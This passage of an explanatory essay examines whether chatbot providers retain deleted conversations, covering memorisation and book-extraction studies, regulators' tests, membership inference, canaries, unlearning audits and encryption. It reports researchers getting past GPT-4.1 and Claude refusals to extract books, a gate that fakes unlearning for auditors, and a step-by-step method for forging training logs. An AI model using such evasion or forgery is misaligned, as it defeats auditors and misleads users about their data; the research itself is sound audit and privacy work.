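A copy kept for training is therefore a surviving copy in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's terms exclude de-identified chats from its deletion promise, but that defence depends on the filter having removed identifying details. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the cleaned data might still identify people. If the filter missed the patient's name on the blood-test photo, OpenAI could hardly call the copy de-identified.

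### What a model memorises

During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. One document usually has a tiny effect, but sometimes the model gives a particular passage a much higher probability than it gives to similar text it was not trained on. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised passage.

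The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token have a large effect. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 99% chance will reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a model memorises and what can be extracted from it. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B short stretches of *The Da Vinci Code* and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens. For comparison, they did the same with a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. About 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages with a higher probability than any passage of the newer book's own prose, but only 12.3% of it was likely to come out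 word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage just above the memorisation threshold had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so extracting it at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Another book in the same training set, *Killer Instinct*, showed almost no memorisation.

A short match between a model's output and a text is weak evidence that the model was trained on that text. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages in its training set and about 1.84% of passages written after training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A user who sees ChatGPT write "your cholesterol is slightly raised" has therefore not shown that it was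 trained on a deleted chat.

Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as evidence of memorization, according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The note disputes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from models after further training. That study counted matches of only five words, pooled them over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the target text. Cooper accepts that some of the study's longer matches, running to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper publicized the criticism because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the study's figures. Anyone basing a deception case on a chat recited by a model would face the same objection.

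Long extractions from commercial products do happen. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four models then on sale:

| Model | Share of the book recovered, almost word for word |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
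| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These are the best results for one very famous book. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

### Why some chats are more at risk

How well a model memorizes a novel that people have copied and quoted all over the internet is a poor guide to how well it memorizes a conversation that happened once. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repetition by planting passages, biographies and chats in the training data of models built for the study, some once and others up to 256 times. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set. A password that appeared once in a small training set left a stronger trace than the same password appearing once in a large one.

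Larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions. Commercial models are much larger than the ones in this experiment, which should increase memorisation, but companies also train them on far more text, which should reduce it.

The finished model had forgotten texts that the researchers planted only in the first quarter of training. When they planted the texts only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they spread the same texts throughout.

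The planted chats were hard to exploit. Wei and colleagues gave each speaker a random username, then described a speaker's character and asked the model to choose the right username from ten. Its best accuracy was 34%, on chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked to match a username to a character, the model did little better than chance.

This is mildly reassuring for somebody who asked about a blood test once, but less so for somebody who pastes the same medical history into every new chat, because the training data may then contain dozens of copies of it.

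Companies may also use chats for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised collection of text. A model is more likely to memorise this text because it comes late in training and there is less of it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test on two small models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The experimenters gave each model the text that came before a phone number and checked whether it supplied the right digits.

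| Model | Numbers recovered when the email appeared once | When it appeared twice | When it appeared five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 94.4% |

The figures for a single appearance are surprisingly high, but they may overstate the effect of fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models could have been trained on some of them before fine-tuning. The test also assumed that the attacker already had the preceding text, which few people other than the user would have.

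The fine-tuning method affects how much a model memorises, but changing it may not be enough to prevent leaks. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, caused far less memorisation than adjusting the whole model. But the phone-number experiment also used LoRA. One likely explanation is that the first study looked for copied passages and the second for a few digits. A model may reveal the most sensitive detail in a conversation even if it can't reproduce the conversation itself.

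### Removing a conversation's influence

A company that wants to remove a chat's effect on a model has four main options, which vary enormously in cost.

**Retraining.** The company deletes the chat from the training set and trains the model again from the beginning. This is the standard for what researchers call exact unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning as exact if it produces any given model with the same probability as running the training procedure *A* on the training set *D* without *D*f, the part to be forgotten. The definition refers to probability because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different weights.

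Retraining removes the chat's influence completely, but no company would repeat a training run costing many millions of dollars for one user. A cheaper version, SISA, divides the training set into parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. To remove a chat's influence, the company retrains only the small model that was trained on it. With 20 equal parts, one request costs about a twentieth of full retraining. But 100 requests scattered at random would probably affect all 20 parts, leaving no saving. The company must also choose this design before training the model.

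In **approximate unlearning**, the company adjusts the existing weights so that the model is close to one that never saw the chat. Some methods estimate how the chat changed the weights and subtract that effect, or add random noise to hide it. Others aim only to make the model answer questions about the chat as a retrained model would, even if its weights are quite different. Xue and colleagues give deleting a customer's chat history as an example of what unlearning is for. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but they may leave traces of the chat, and checking whether they worked is difficult.

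The company can **block the output** by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter that stops certain text from reaching the user. This takes little time or money, but the memorised text stays in the weights. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% figure is weak evidence of how much of the book it had memorised. Ahmed and colleagues also got past the initial refusals of both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A filter for one person's chat also needs some record of what to look for, which is awkward to keep after a deletion request.

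One option is to wait, since companies replace their models often and a chat's influence on a model stops mattering to most people once nobody can use that model. Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer on Claude's ordinary menu by the end of November 2025, less than three months after they told Anthropic about their results. Waiting costs nothing extra. But withdrawing a model doesn't erase its weights, and if the chat is still in the training set, the replacement may learn it again. So erasing the training copy is worthwhile even when the company leaves the current model alone.

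### Whether a model can count as a surviving copy

The second premise depends on what counts as a surviving copy, and nobody has settled whether a model can be one. Privacy regulators have come closest to settling it by asking whether a model contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) most clearly rejects the idea that people have a right to erasure over a trained model. It argues that a model breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments refers to anybody. The paper also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn the weights back into the training data. On this view, people can still demand the erasure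 of what they typed and of what the system produced.

Hamburg's data protection authority acknowledged that researchers had extracted personal details from fine-tuned models. But it argued that this usually took deliberate attacks, and that under European law, ways of identifying people don't count if they are illegal or need disproportionate effort. Checking the extracted details would also require the original training data, which outsiders rarely have.

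The argument about fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, none of which refers to anybody. The relevant question is whether something can put the numbers back in the right order. The argument about effort is better, but later evidence weakens it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter* when Ahmed and colleagues simply asked them to. A user who has kept a copy of a deleted chat can also check for a match without the company's training data. But Hamburg may well be right that nobody could, with reasonable effort, extract an obscure chat that appeared only once.

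Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial. The authority reportedly gave up that position in 2025, at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training.

By then the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, had taken a different line. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are "insignificant":

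- the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set
- the likelihood that somebody could obtain such data through queries, even by accident.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. They also review the company's documents on how it limited personal data in training and tested the model against attacks. A company that never ran such tests will struggle to show that its model is anonymous.

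The Swiss law firm Vischer takes a position between these two in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as what identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is likely to use that prompt in a given application. The same weights could then contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that only sorts invoices.

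California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This test is simpler than the European one and depends only on what the system can produce. The law does not specify how likely the output must be, or whether a system is still "capable" if a filter blocks the text.

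In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a copyright case about song lyrics, a German court similarly held that both a model's output and the memorised text in its weights could be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026.

None of these authorities decides what counts as deception in the United States. The FTC would ask what a reasonable user understood by "delete", so a promise to delete might be misleading under American law even if the model contained no personal data in Hamburg's sense. The order that made Everalbum destroy its models does not settle the point either, because it was mainly about consent. The regulators' reasoning is still useful because it distinguishes between cases that might all be described as keeping a "copy".

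### Three versions of the blood-test chat

Suppose the user deleted the blood-test chat and the provider erased the log and the backups on time, but the provider had already trained a model on the chat. The table applies each authority's test to the model's weights alone.

| What the model does | Hamburg, 2024 | EDPB | California, AB 1008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the chat word for word | No personal data in the model, though the output may contain some | Personal data, if the chat identifies someone | Personal information, if the chat identifies someone |
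| Shows only a statistical link to the chat | No personal data | Depends on what the link reveals | Probably not |
| Shows no detectable trace | No personal data | Anonymous as to this chat, if the company can support the claim | No |

If a model recites a chat that the provider promised to delete from its systems, the model is a surviving copy under the second premise, because the provider can still produce the words. The provider might object that weights are not a file. But Amazon could have made a stronger argument, that a transcript is not a recording, and the FTC still charged it with deception.

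The provider could argue that the user had left training switched on and that its terms exempted de-identified chats. This defense would probably fail if the recited text included the user's name. Without the name, the promise would be more misleading than false, since few people who leave a default setting alone expect a chatbot to repeat their words to a stranger.

The danger also depends on what prompts the model to recite the chat. If an ordinary question about cholesterol is enough, any customer might see it. If somebody has to type in the first half, the chat can mainly be retrieved by the user who had it, who already knows what it says. The second model is less dangerous, but both models have kept text that the provider promised to delete.

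**The model shows only a statistical link.** Here the model never reproduces the chat, but it assigns slightly higher probability to the chat's wording than to that of similar chats it was not trained on. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a record was in the training set, might detect this. In a footnote, Hamburg distinguished such tests from extraction because they indicate that a company probably used particular data but do not show that the model stores it.

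That distinction is sound. If people can learn from the model only that a chat was probably in the training set, they can't read the chat, and it would be a stretch to call the model a copy of it. The same applies to the many passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract, although Cooper and colleagues rightly call them memorised.

The link would still be evidence against a different promise, such as "we do not train on your chats". It could also reveal something private in itself. If a model was fine-tuned only on conversations from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's chat was among them would reveal that the person had been in contact with the clinic, so the EDPB's test might cover it.

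**The model shows no detectable trace.** All three authorities would probably accept this model, and it should also pass under the second premise. A user who was told that a chat was gone has not been misled merely because training on it changed the model's weights by an amount nobody can measure. Otherwise, any provider that had trained on a chat would have to retrain its models before it could truthfully say it had deleted that chat.

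But failing to find a trace is weak evidence that none exists. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model may have memorised text that a particular prompt does not bring out. Even if the model retains no trace, the provider may still have its training copy. Wei and colleagues' models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while the texts remained in the files. Likewise, a provider could have a model with no trace of the blood test and a training set that still held the photograph.

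## Testing whether a trained model still holds a conversation

To find out whether a model has kept any of a deleted chat, a tester has to compare the model's behaviour with how it would probably behave if the provider had never trained it on the chat. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot without the chat, so they have to estimate how it would behave, and most of the tests' weaknesses come from poor estimates.

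### Prompting for the text

The simplest test needs only the app and a saved copy of the chat. The user picks a long passage that nobody could guess, types in the words that came before it and checks whether the model continues with the passage. The user repeats this many times, then does the same with a similar passage that no company has ever received, to see how often the model produces a match by luck.

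The test is best run from a new account with web search turned off. Otherwise the chatbot might take the words from a saved memory or an old conversation. That would show that the provider still had a copy somewhere, but not that the copy was in the weights.

If a model reproduces a long passage from a conversation word for word, and the user never posted the text elsewhere, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on the conversation. Failure to reproduce the passage is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because models rarely reproduce text that appeared only once in a huge training set.

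### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for a statistical link to the chat instead of recited text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied a basic version that needs only the ability to query a model. They tested classification models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets held hospital discharge records. With a language model, the test usually has four steps:

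1. The tester calculates a statistic for the chat, such as the average log probability that the model gives its tokens.
2. The tester allows for how predictable the text is. Any model gives "thank you for your help" a high probability, so the tester subtracts the score from a reference model that has not trained on the chat.
3. The tester sets a threshold using similar texts that are known to be outside the training set. If 1% of those texts score above the threshold, the test has a false positive rate of 1%.
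4. The tester flags the chat if its score is above the threshold. The share of genuine training texts that the test flags is its true positive rate.

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, and that before testing there was a 10% chance that the provider had trained on the chat. Out of 1,000 such chats, 100 would be in the training set and 900 would not. The test would flag 5 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so 5 of the 14 flagged chats would be genuine:

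(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 36%

A flag therefore raises the probability that the chat is in the training set from 10% to about 36%. That might be a good reason for the FTC to question the provider, but a false alarm would still be more likely. If the test doesn't flag the chat, the probability falls only to 9.6%, because 95 of the 986 unflagged chats would be in the training set.

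### How well membership inference works on language models

These rates are realistic. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the test nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for subject and difficulty, they flipped a coin to decide which one to insert into the training data. They changed nothing else in the data. The institute's released model was therefore the same model without the inserted documents, so it could serve as the reference.

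The researchers focused on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of these pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner, so the effect was clearly real. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined statistic raised this to 8.8%. No test without a reference model identified more than 1.6%.

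Other recent results depend heavily on how the model was trained. Researchers often report a test's AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 tests on texts matched to remove misleading differences, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports 0.86 and 0.91 for two small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A chat is therefore probably easier to detect if the provider used it for fine-tuning.

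Repetition also makes text easier to detect. With research papers, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since Banaei and colleagues had only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that a medical history pasted into eight chats is much easier to detect than one pasted into a single chat.

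Short texts were also sometimes easier to detect. When the researchers set a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they detected 52% of them. Chats are often short questions and answers too, so they may be easier to detect than research papers. But the 52% figure relied on a reference model that no outsider would have for a commercial chatbot. Using separate thresholds, the average detection rate across all document types was 16.5% with this ideal reference and 2.8% with an earlier published version of the model.

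**Similar texts.** Training a model on some research papers also raised the probability it gave to other papers that the researchers had never inserted. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of other people's blood-test chats would probably give this user's chat a higher probability, even if the provider had never used it. The comparison texts must therefore closely resemble the text being tested. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 uninserted papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

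*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a company could discredit an auditor's evidence in court just by showing that the auditor's test also flags similar records the company never trained on.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, that evidence of this kind is convincing only if the tester knows the test's false positive rate. This is how often the test wrongly identifies a model as having trained on the data. Outsiders can't measure that rate because they don't know exactly what is in a commercial training set and can't afford to retrain the model without the data. The objection doesn't apply to Banaei and colleagues, who controlled the training data, but it applies to almost any user who wants to test ChatGPT.

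Testing many chats together can give strong evidence even when the evidence for each one is weak. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the researchers had trained the model on the inserted documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the earlier published version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs.

Users could copy this design by writing chats in pairs, flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to send, and later deleting the ones they sent. They might then show that the provider had trained on their chats as a group, but not whether it had trained on any particular chat. They would also need the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot app does not display.

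### Canaries and watermarks

A canary, a piece of text planted in the training data, avoids the problem of the unknown false positive rate because the tester chooses it at random. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) described the method and applied it to Smart Compose, a Google text-prediction model trained on billions of sequences. Suppose a user picks one of the million possible six-digit numbers at random and types "My locker code is 482917" into a chat. After the provider has trained a model, the tester calculates the probability the model gives to the sentence with each of the million numbers, then ranks the numbers by probability.

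The result is the canary's exposure, which *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) explains as how much the model reduces the uncertainty of guessing the secret:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the real one)

If the real number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), which is about 20 bits. A number that was never in the training set would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first, so its rank is unlikely to be luck. If the real number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits, and a number that was never in the training set would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking at least that high.

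The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible strings, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes, so a tester should report that number too. The tester should also report the result for every canary. A tester who planted 1,000 canaries and reported only the best result would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a number rank first by luck.

A positive result from a canary is much stronger evidence than one from an ordinary membership test, even if canaries detect training no more often. The earlier example assumed a 10% prior, a 5% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. If the false positive rate is one in a million instead, a canary that ranks first raises the probability that the provider trained on the chat from 10% to more than 99.9%.

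Ranking can reveal traces of a conversation that are too weak to ever appear in the model's output, but it requires access to token probabilities. An ordinary user can only ask the chatbot to complete the sentence. A correct first answer is as convincing as a first-place ranking. Getting the right number once in 1,000 tries is much less convincing, because 1,000 different guesses would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

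The main drawback is that the user has to plan ahead, because nobody can add a canary to a chat that a provider has already used for training. The canary also has to get past the provider's filters. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, removes account numbers, so a few random words might survive where a number would not. The user must also keep the canary secret, because a copy posted online could reach the training set from there.

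**Watermarks** spread the random choice through ordinary text. For example, a user could write two versions of each sentence in a 20-sentence message and flip a coin to choose between them. This gives 2²⁰ possible messages, slightly over a million, and the user sends only one. If the model gives that message a higher probability than any of the others, the evidence is as strong as for the locker code. A filter is also less likely to remove natural sentences. But a user of the app has no practical way to run this test, because the test depends on small differences in probability.

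Zhang, Das and their co-authors accept canaries, watermarks and extraction as sound ways to prove that a company trained a model on someone's data.

### What a hit or a miss says about the promise

Suppose a user types a canary into a chat in January, the provider trains a model on the chat in February, and the user deletes the chat in March. If a tester finds in April that the canary ranks first, this refutes any claim that the model no longer holds the chat. It shows that the provider broke its deletion promise only if the promise covered models already trained on the chat.

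Anthropic's promise not to train future models on deleted chats would be true in this example, because the training came before the deletion. A promise to remove the chat from every model would be false. A promise to delete it from the company's "systems" is probably false only if the model outputs the canary, because a high rank alone shows only a statistical link.

A hit in a model released a year later would be more damaging, but the provider might still have an innocent explanation. Companies can build a new model by training an old one further, which may not remove traces of earlier data. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through the official later stages of training, 89% of the average effect remained. An investigator would need the provider's records to establish when the chat was used in training.

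If a test finds nothing, that is only weak evidence in the provider's favour, because the model may hold a trace that the test did not bring out. In the canary example, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9.5%. A test that caught 79% of training texts, as the test on papers repeated eight times did, would lower it to 2.3%. But outsiders rarely know how sensitive a test is on a commercial model.

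A tester could find out by planting more canaries, say 200 in similar chats, and deleting half of the chats before the next round of training. If tests of a later model recover 40 canaries from the remaining chats and none from the deleted ones, the provider has almost certainly treated the two groups differently. Failing to recover a deleted canary is then evidence that the provider kept the deleted chats out of training, but they could still be in its log.

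### Checking a claim that a model has forgotten

A provider might go further and say it has used unlearning to remove a chat's influence from a model. An auditor could then compare the model before and after unlearning, but three papers from 2026 show how this comparison can go wrong.

Evaluators often run a membership test on the deleted records and on records the model never trained on. If the test can't tell the two groups apart, they conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) checked this reasoning on two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 texts, then started again and fine-tuned it on only 800 of them. The second version was never fine-tuned on the other 200 texts, so a sound test should give it an AUC near 0.5, which is no better than chance.

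For scientific abstracts, the result was 0.47 with both models. For books, it was 0.12 with one model and 0.26 with the other, so the test would have rejected a genuine deletion. This is probably because the comparison books came from a different group. When the researchers used spare texts from the same pool for the second model, its result rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

They then audited three kinds of approximate unlearning on the abstracts, where the test had worked. A model passed if its membership score was near chance, the change was concentrated on the deleted texts, and it lost little ability on other text. None of the settings they tried passed. Four of the seven settings in one series brought the average membership score close to chance, but only by ruining the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on average for the texts it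 was supposed to keep.

When deletions are rare, even an excellent detector can flag many kept texts by mistake. Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors compared the model before and after deletion and had an AUC above 0.99. But if there were 100 kept texts for every deleted one, only 37% to 79% of the texts these detectors flagged would be deleted ones.

This audit is a good way to check a small fine-tuned model. The auditor must know exactly which texts were used in the fine-tuning and repeat it without some of them, so the method would not suit a large model's whole training run. The results also may not apply to larger models.

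Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much less probable a text is under the unlearned model than under the original. If this gap is large for deleted texts and close to zero for others, the provider can show it to an auditor as evidence of deletion. But the change may also make the model's answers look odd, and a stranger who noticed could infer that somebody had asked for that information to be deleted. The researchers tested eleven unlearning methods, and none simultaneously provided evidence of deletion, hid the deletion from strangers, forgot the deleted data and kept the model's other knowledge.

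Their solution gives auditors and the public different access. If the gap is too small to serve as evidence, the provider trains the model further to widen it, and an auditor with both models can measure the result. The public sees only screened answers. The original model drafts each answer, and if a draft has a large gap, the system rejects it and tries again without the words that caused the gap.

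Widening the gap made deletions easier for outside attackers to detect. For one method, an attacker's advantage rose from 0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is certainty. Screening then reduced the advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method.

This arrangement is a poor way to keep a deletion promise because the provider still needs the original model, which trained on the deleted chat, to draft every answer. An auditor who finds a large gap can conclude that the second model differs from the first, but the first still holds whatever it learned from the chat. Screening can also block harmless answers. On a set of news articles where the deleted and retained texts overlapped heavily, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The method is unsuitable for models with public weights because anyone with both versions might use the gap to recover the deleted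 data.

A dishonest provider may be able to pass an audit without changing the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built a gate that recognises the exact records a user has asked to delete. When an auditor submits one of them, the gate returns an answer like those the model gives for similar records it never trained on. All other queries reach the unchanged model. For requests to delete whole categories, the researchers altered only the model's final layer. Three checks that rely on the model's outputs accepted about 97% of these faked deletions.

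The researchers then built a check that runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on the same records and compares their internal activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. The claim passes only if at least two of four measures changed more for the deleted records than for similar records that the provider kept. The check was right about 99% of the time for categories and 95% for individual records, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

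The check was less reliable when a provider had removed only some of the records it was asked to remove. When the provider had removed three-quarters of them, the check still accepted its claim in 84% of the category tests and 65% of the individual ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so nobody yet knows how well the check would work on a chatbot. The gate also detects only exact copies, so an auditor might get past a similar gate in a chatbot by rewording the prompt. The larger problem is that the provider supplies both models, and the check can't show that the unlearned model is the one answering customers. Showing that would require hardware attestation or something similar.

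Looking inside the model may not always be enough to verify deletion. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing checks into two types and found ways for a provider to pass both while keeping the information. Xue and colleagues warn that a provider could also publish only the checks it passes, because a model can pass one and fail another.

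### Forged training records

An auditor could ask the provider to prove how it trained the model instead of testing the finished model. In one method, called proof-of-learning, the provider saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used at each step. The auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved copies. The auditor has to allow a small error because different computers round numbers differently.

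A provider that claimed to have retrained a model without a deleted chat could submit a log in which the chat never appears. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how to forge such a log. Each training step changes the weights according to the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average effect. The provider can therefore keep the model as it is and rewrite the log:

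1. It finds every step whose batch included the deleted record.
2. It draws many other batches at random from the remaining data.
3. It picks the batch that would have changed the weights most nearly as the original did, and writes that one into the log.

The auditor repeats the step with the substitute batch and gets almost the right weights. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the error was about one in a million. Larger batches made forging easier, because their averages differ less.

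"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's final weights nor a log of them can prove unlearning, and that an auditor has to verify the process itself. The paper's experiment in forging a log was a first demonstration, and the paper acknowledges that a stricter check might catch that particular forgery. A forged log also doesn't change what the model outputs, so a provider whose model still recites the chat has a problem whatever the log contains.

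Later work offers more hope of detecting false deletion claims. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) proves that, under certain mathematical assumptions, data that can imitate a deleted record's effect is extremely rare, so an auditor could in principle detect a false claim. Thudi and colleagues easily found substitutes by random sampling, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the size of the permitted error explains the difference. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It is designed to resist two known forging methods. But a proof covers only the training run it describes, and the provider could still have a second model or another copy of the chat.

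### Who can run each test

| Test | User of the app | Researcher with query access | Auditor with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for the text | Yes, with a saved copy of the chat | Yes, with many more attempts | Yes, and can calculate the exact probability |
| Membership inference | No | Only if the service returns token probabilities | Yes, though one chat is hard to detect without a close reference model |
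| Canary | Can plant one and ask for it | Can also rank it, given token probabilities | Can rank it if somebody planted it before training |
| Watermark | Can plant one but not measure it | Yes, given token probabilities | Yes, if somebody planted it before training |
| Comparing the model before and after unlearning | No | No | Yes, if the provider supplies both versions |
| Checking the training log | No | No | Only with the log and the training data as well |

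For trained models, the third premise therefore holds in a few favourable cases. An outsider can sometimes show that a model has kept a chat, especially if the chat contained a canary or the user repeated it often. For an ordinary chat sent once and then deleted, neither the user nor a researcher is likely to learn much. An auditor with access to the model's weights can do better but still can't prove that nothing of the chat remains.

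An auditor who could also see the training set could search it directly for the chat. This is feasible even at a large scale. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for passages of 40 or more words that matched their documents, and removed 156 documents that overlapped. The search would find a surviving training copy even if the model no longer retained the chat, though it could miss a chat that the provider had reworded. The provider might also hand over an incomplete training set. If the model ranked a canary first but the auditor couldn't find that canary in the files, something would probably be missing from them.

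## Systems built so that outsiders can check that nothing is kept

No audit of a provider, and no message from it, can prove that it kept no copy of a conversation. Copying a chat log leaves the original unchanged, so nothing in the log shows whether somebody copied it before it was erased. An auditor can search every file the provider hands over and still miss one it held back. A provider could wipe a disk in front of a judge, publish a record of every deletion and swear an oath, and a second disk in another building could still hold the conversation.

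A provider may be able to prove the narrower claim that it never had a copy it could read. Or it may be able to show which program handled the conversation, so that outsiders can check whether that program saves anything. The three main designs for this are encryption with keys that only the user holds, erasure by destroying a key, and processing inside protected hardware.

### Keys that stay with the user

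Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the simplest design, the user's device creates the key, encrypts each conversation and sends the provider only the scrambled version. The provider can then keep any number of copies and backups but can't read them. Because the encryption happens on the user's device, outsiders can check the encryption by examining the app and the data it sends, much as Caudill did with Snapchat.

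Encryption works well for messages between people, but a chatbot has to read a question to answer it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that the provider is often one end of the conversation, so encrypting a message in transit doesn't stop the provider from keeping it. Features such as long-term memory also need access to what users have written. During its dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI added encryption on the user's device to its long-term roadmap for ChatGPT.

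Some smaller chatbots already advertise end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the two people communicating can read a message. They include Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, and Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal. Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and people with the right skills can check what code is running. In a forum thread comparing the two services, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, one contributor objected that a remote computer outside the user's control is not enough to justify the label. The objection to the label is fair. A key on the user's device protects saved chats, but the model still needs readable text while it answers, and encryption alone can't show whether the server copies it then.

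### Destroying the key

Encryption also lets a provider erase data that it has trouble finding. The provider gives each customer, or each conversation, a separate key and encrypts every stored copy with it, including the backups. To delete the data, it destroys the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. This could have helped Amazon, whose deletion program repeatedly missed location records in secondary storage, if those records had been encrypted with the same key as the other copies.

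OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says the company encrypts stored business data with AES-256, a standard method whose key nobody could realistically guess. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

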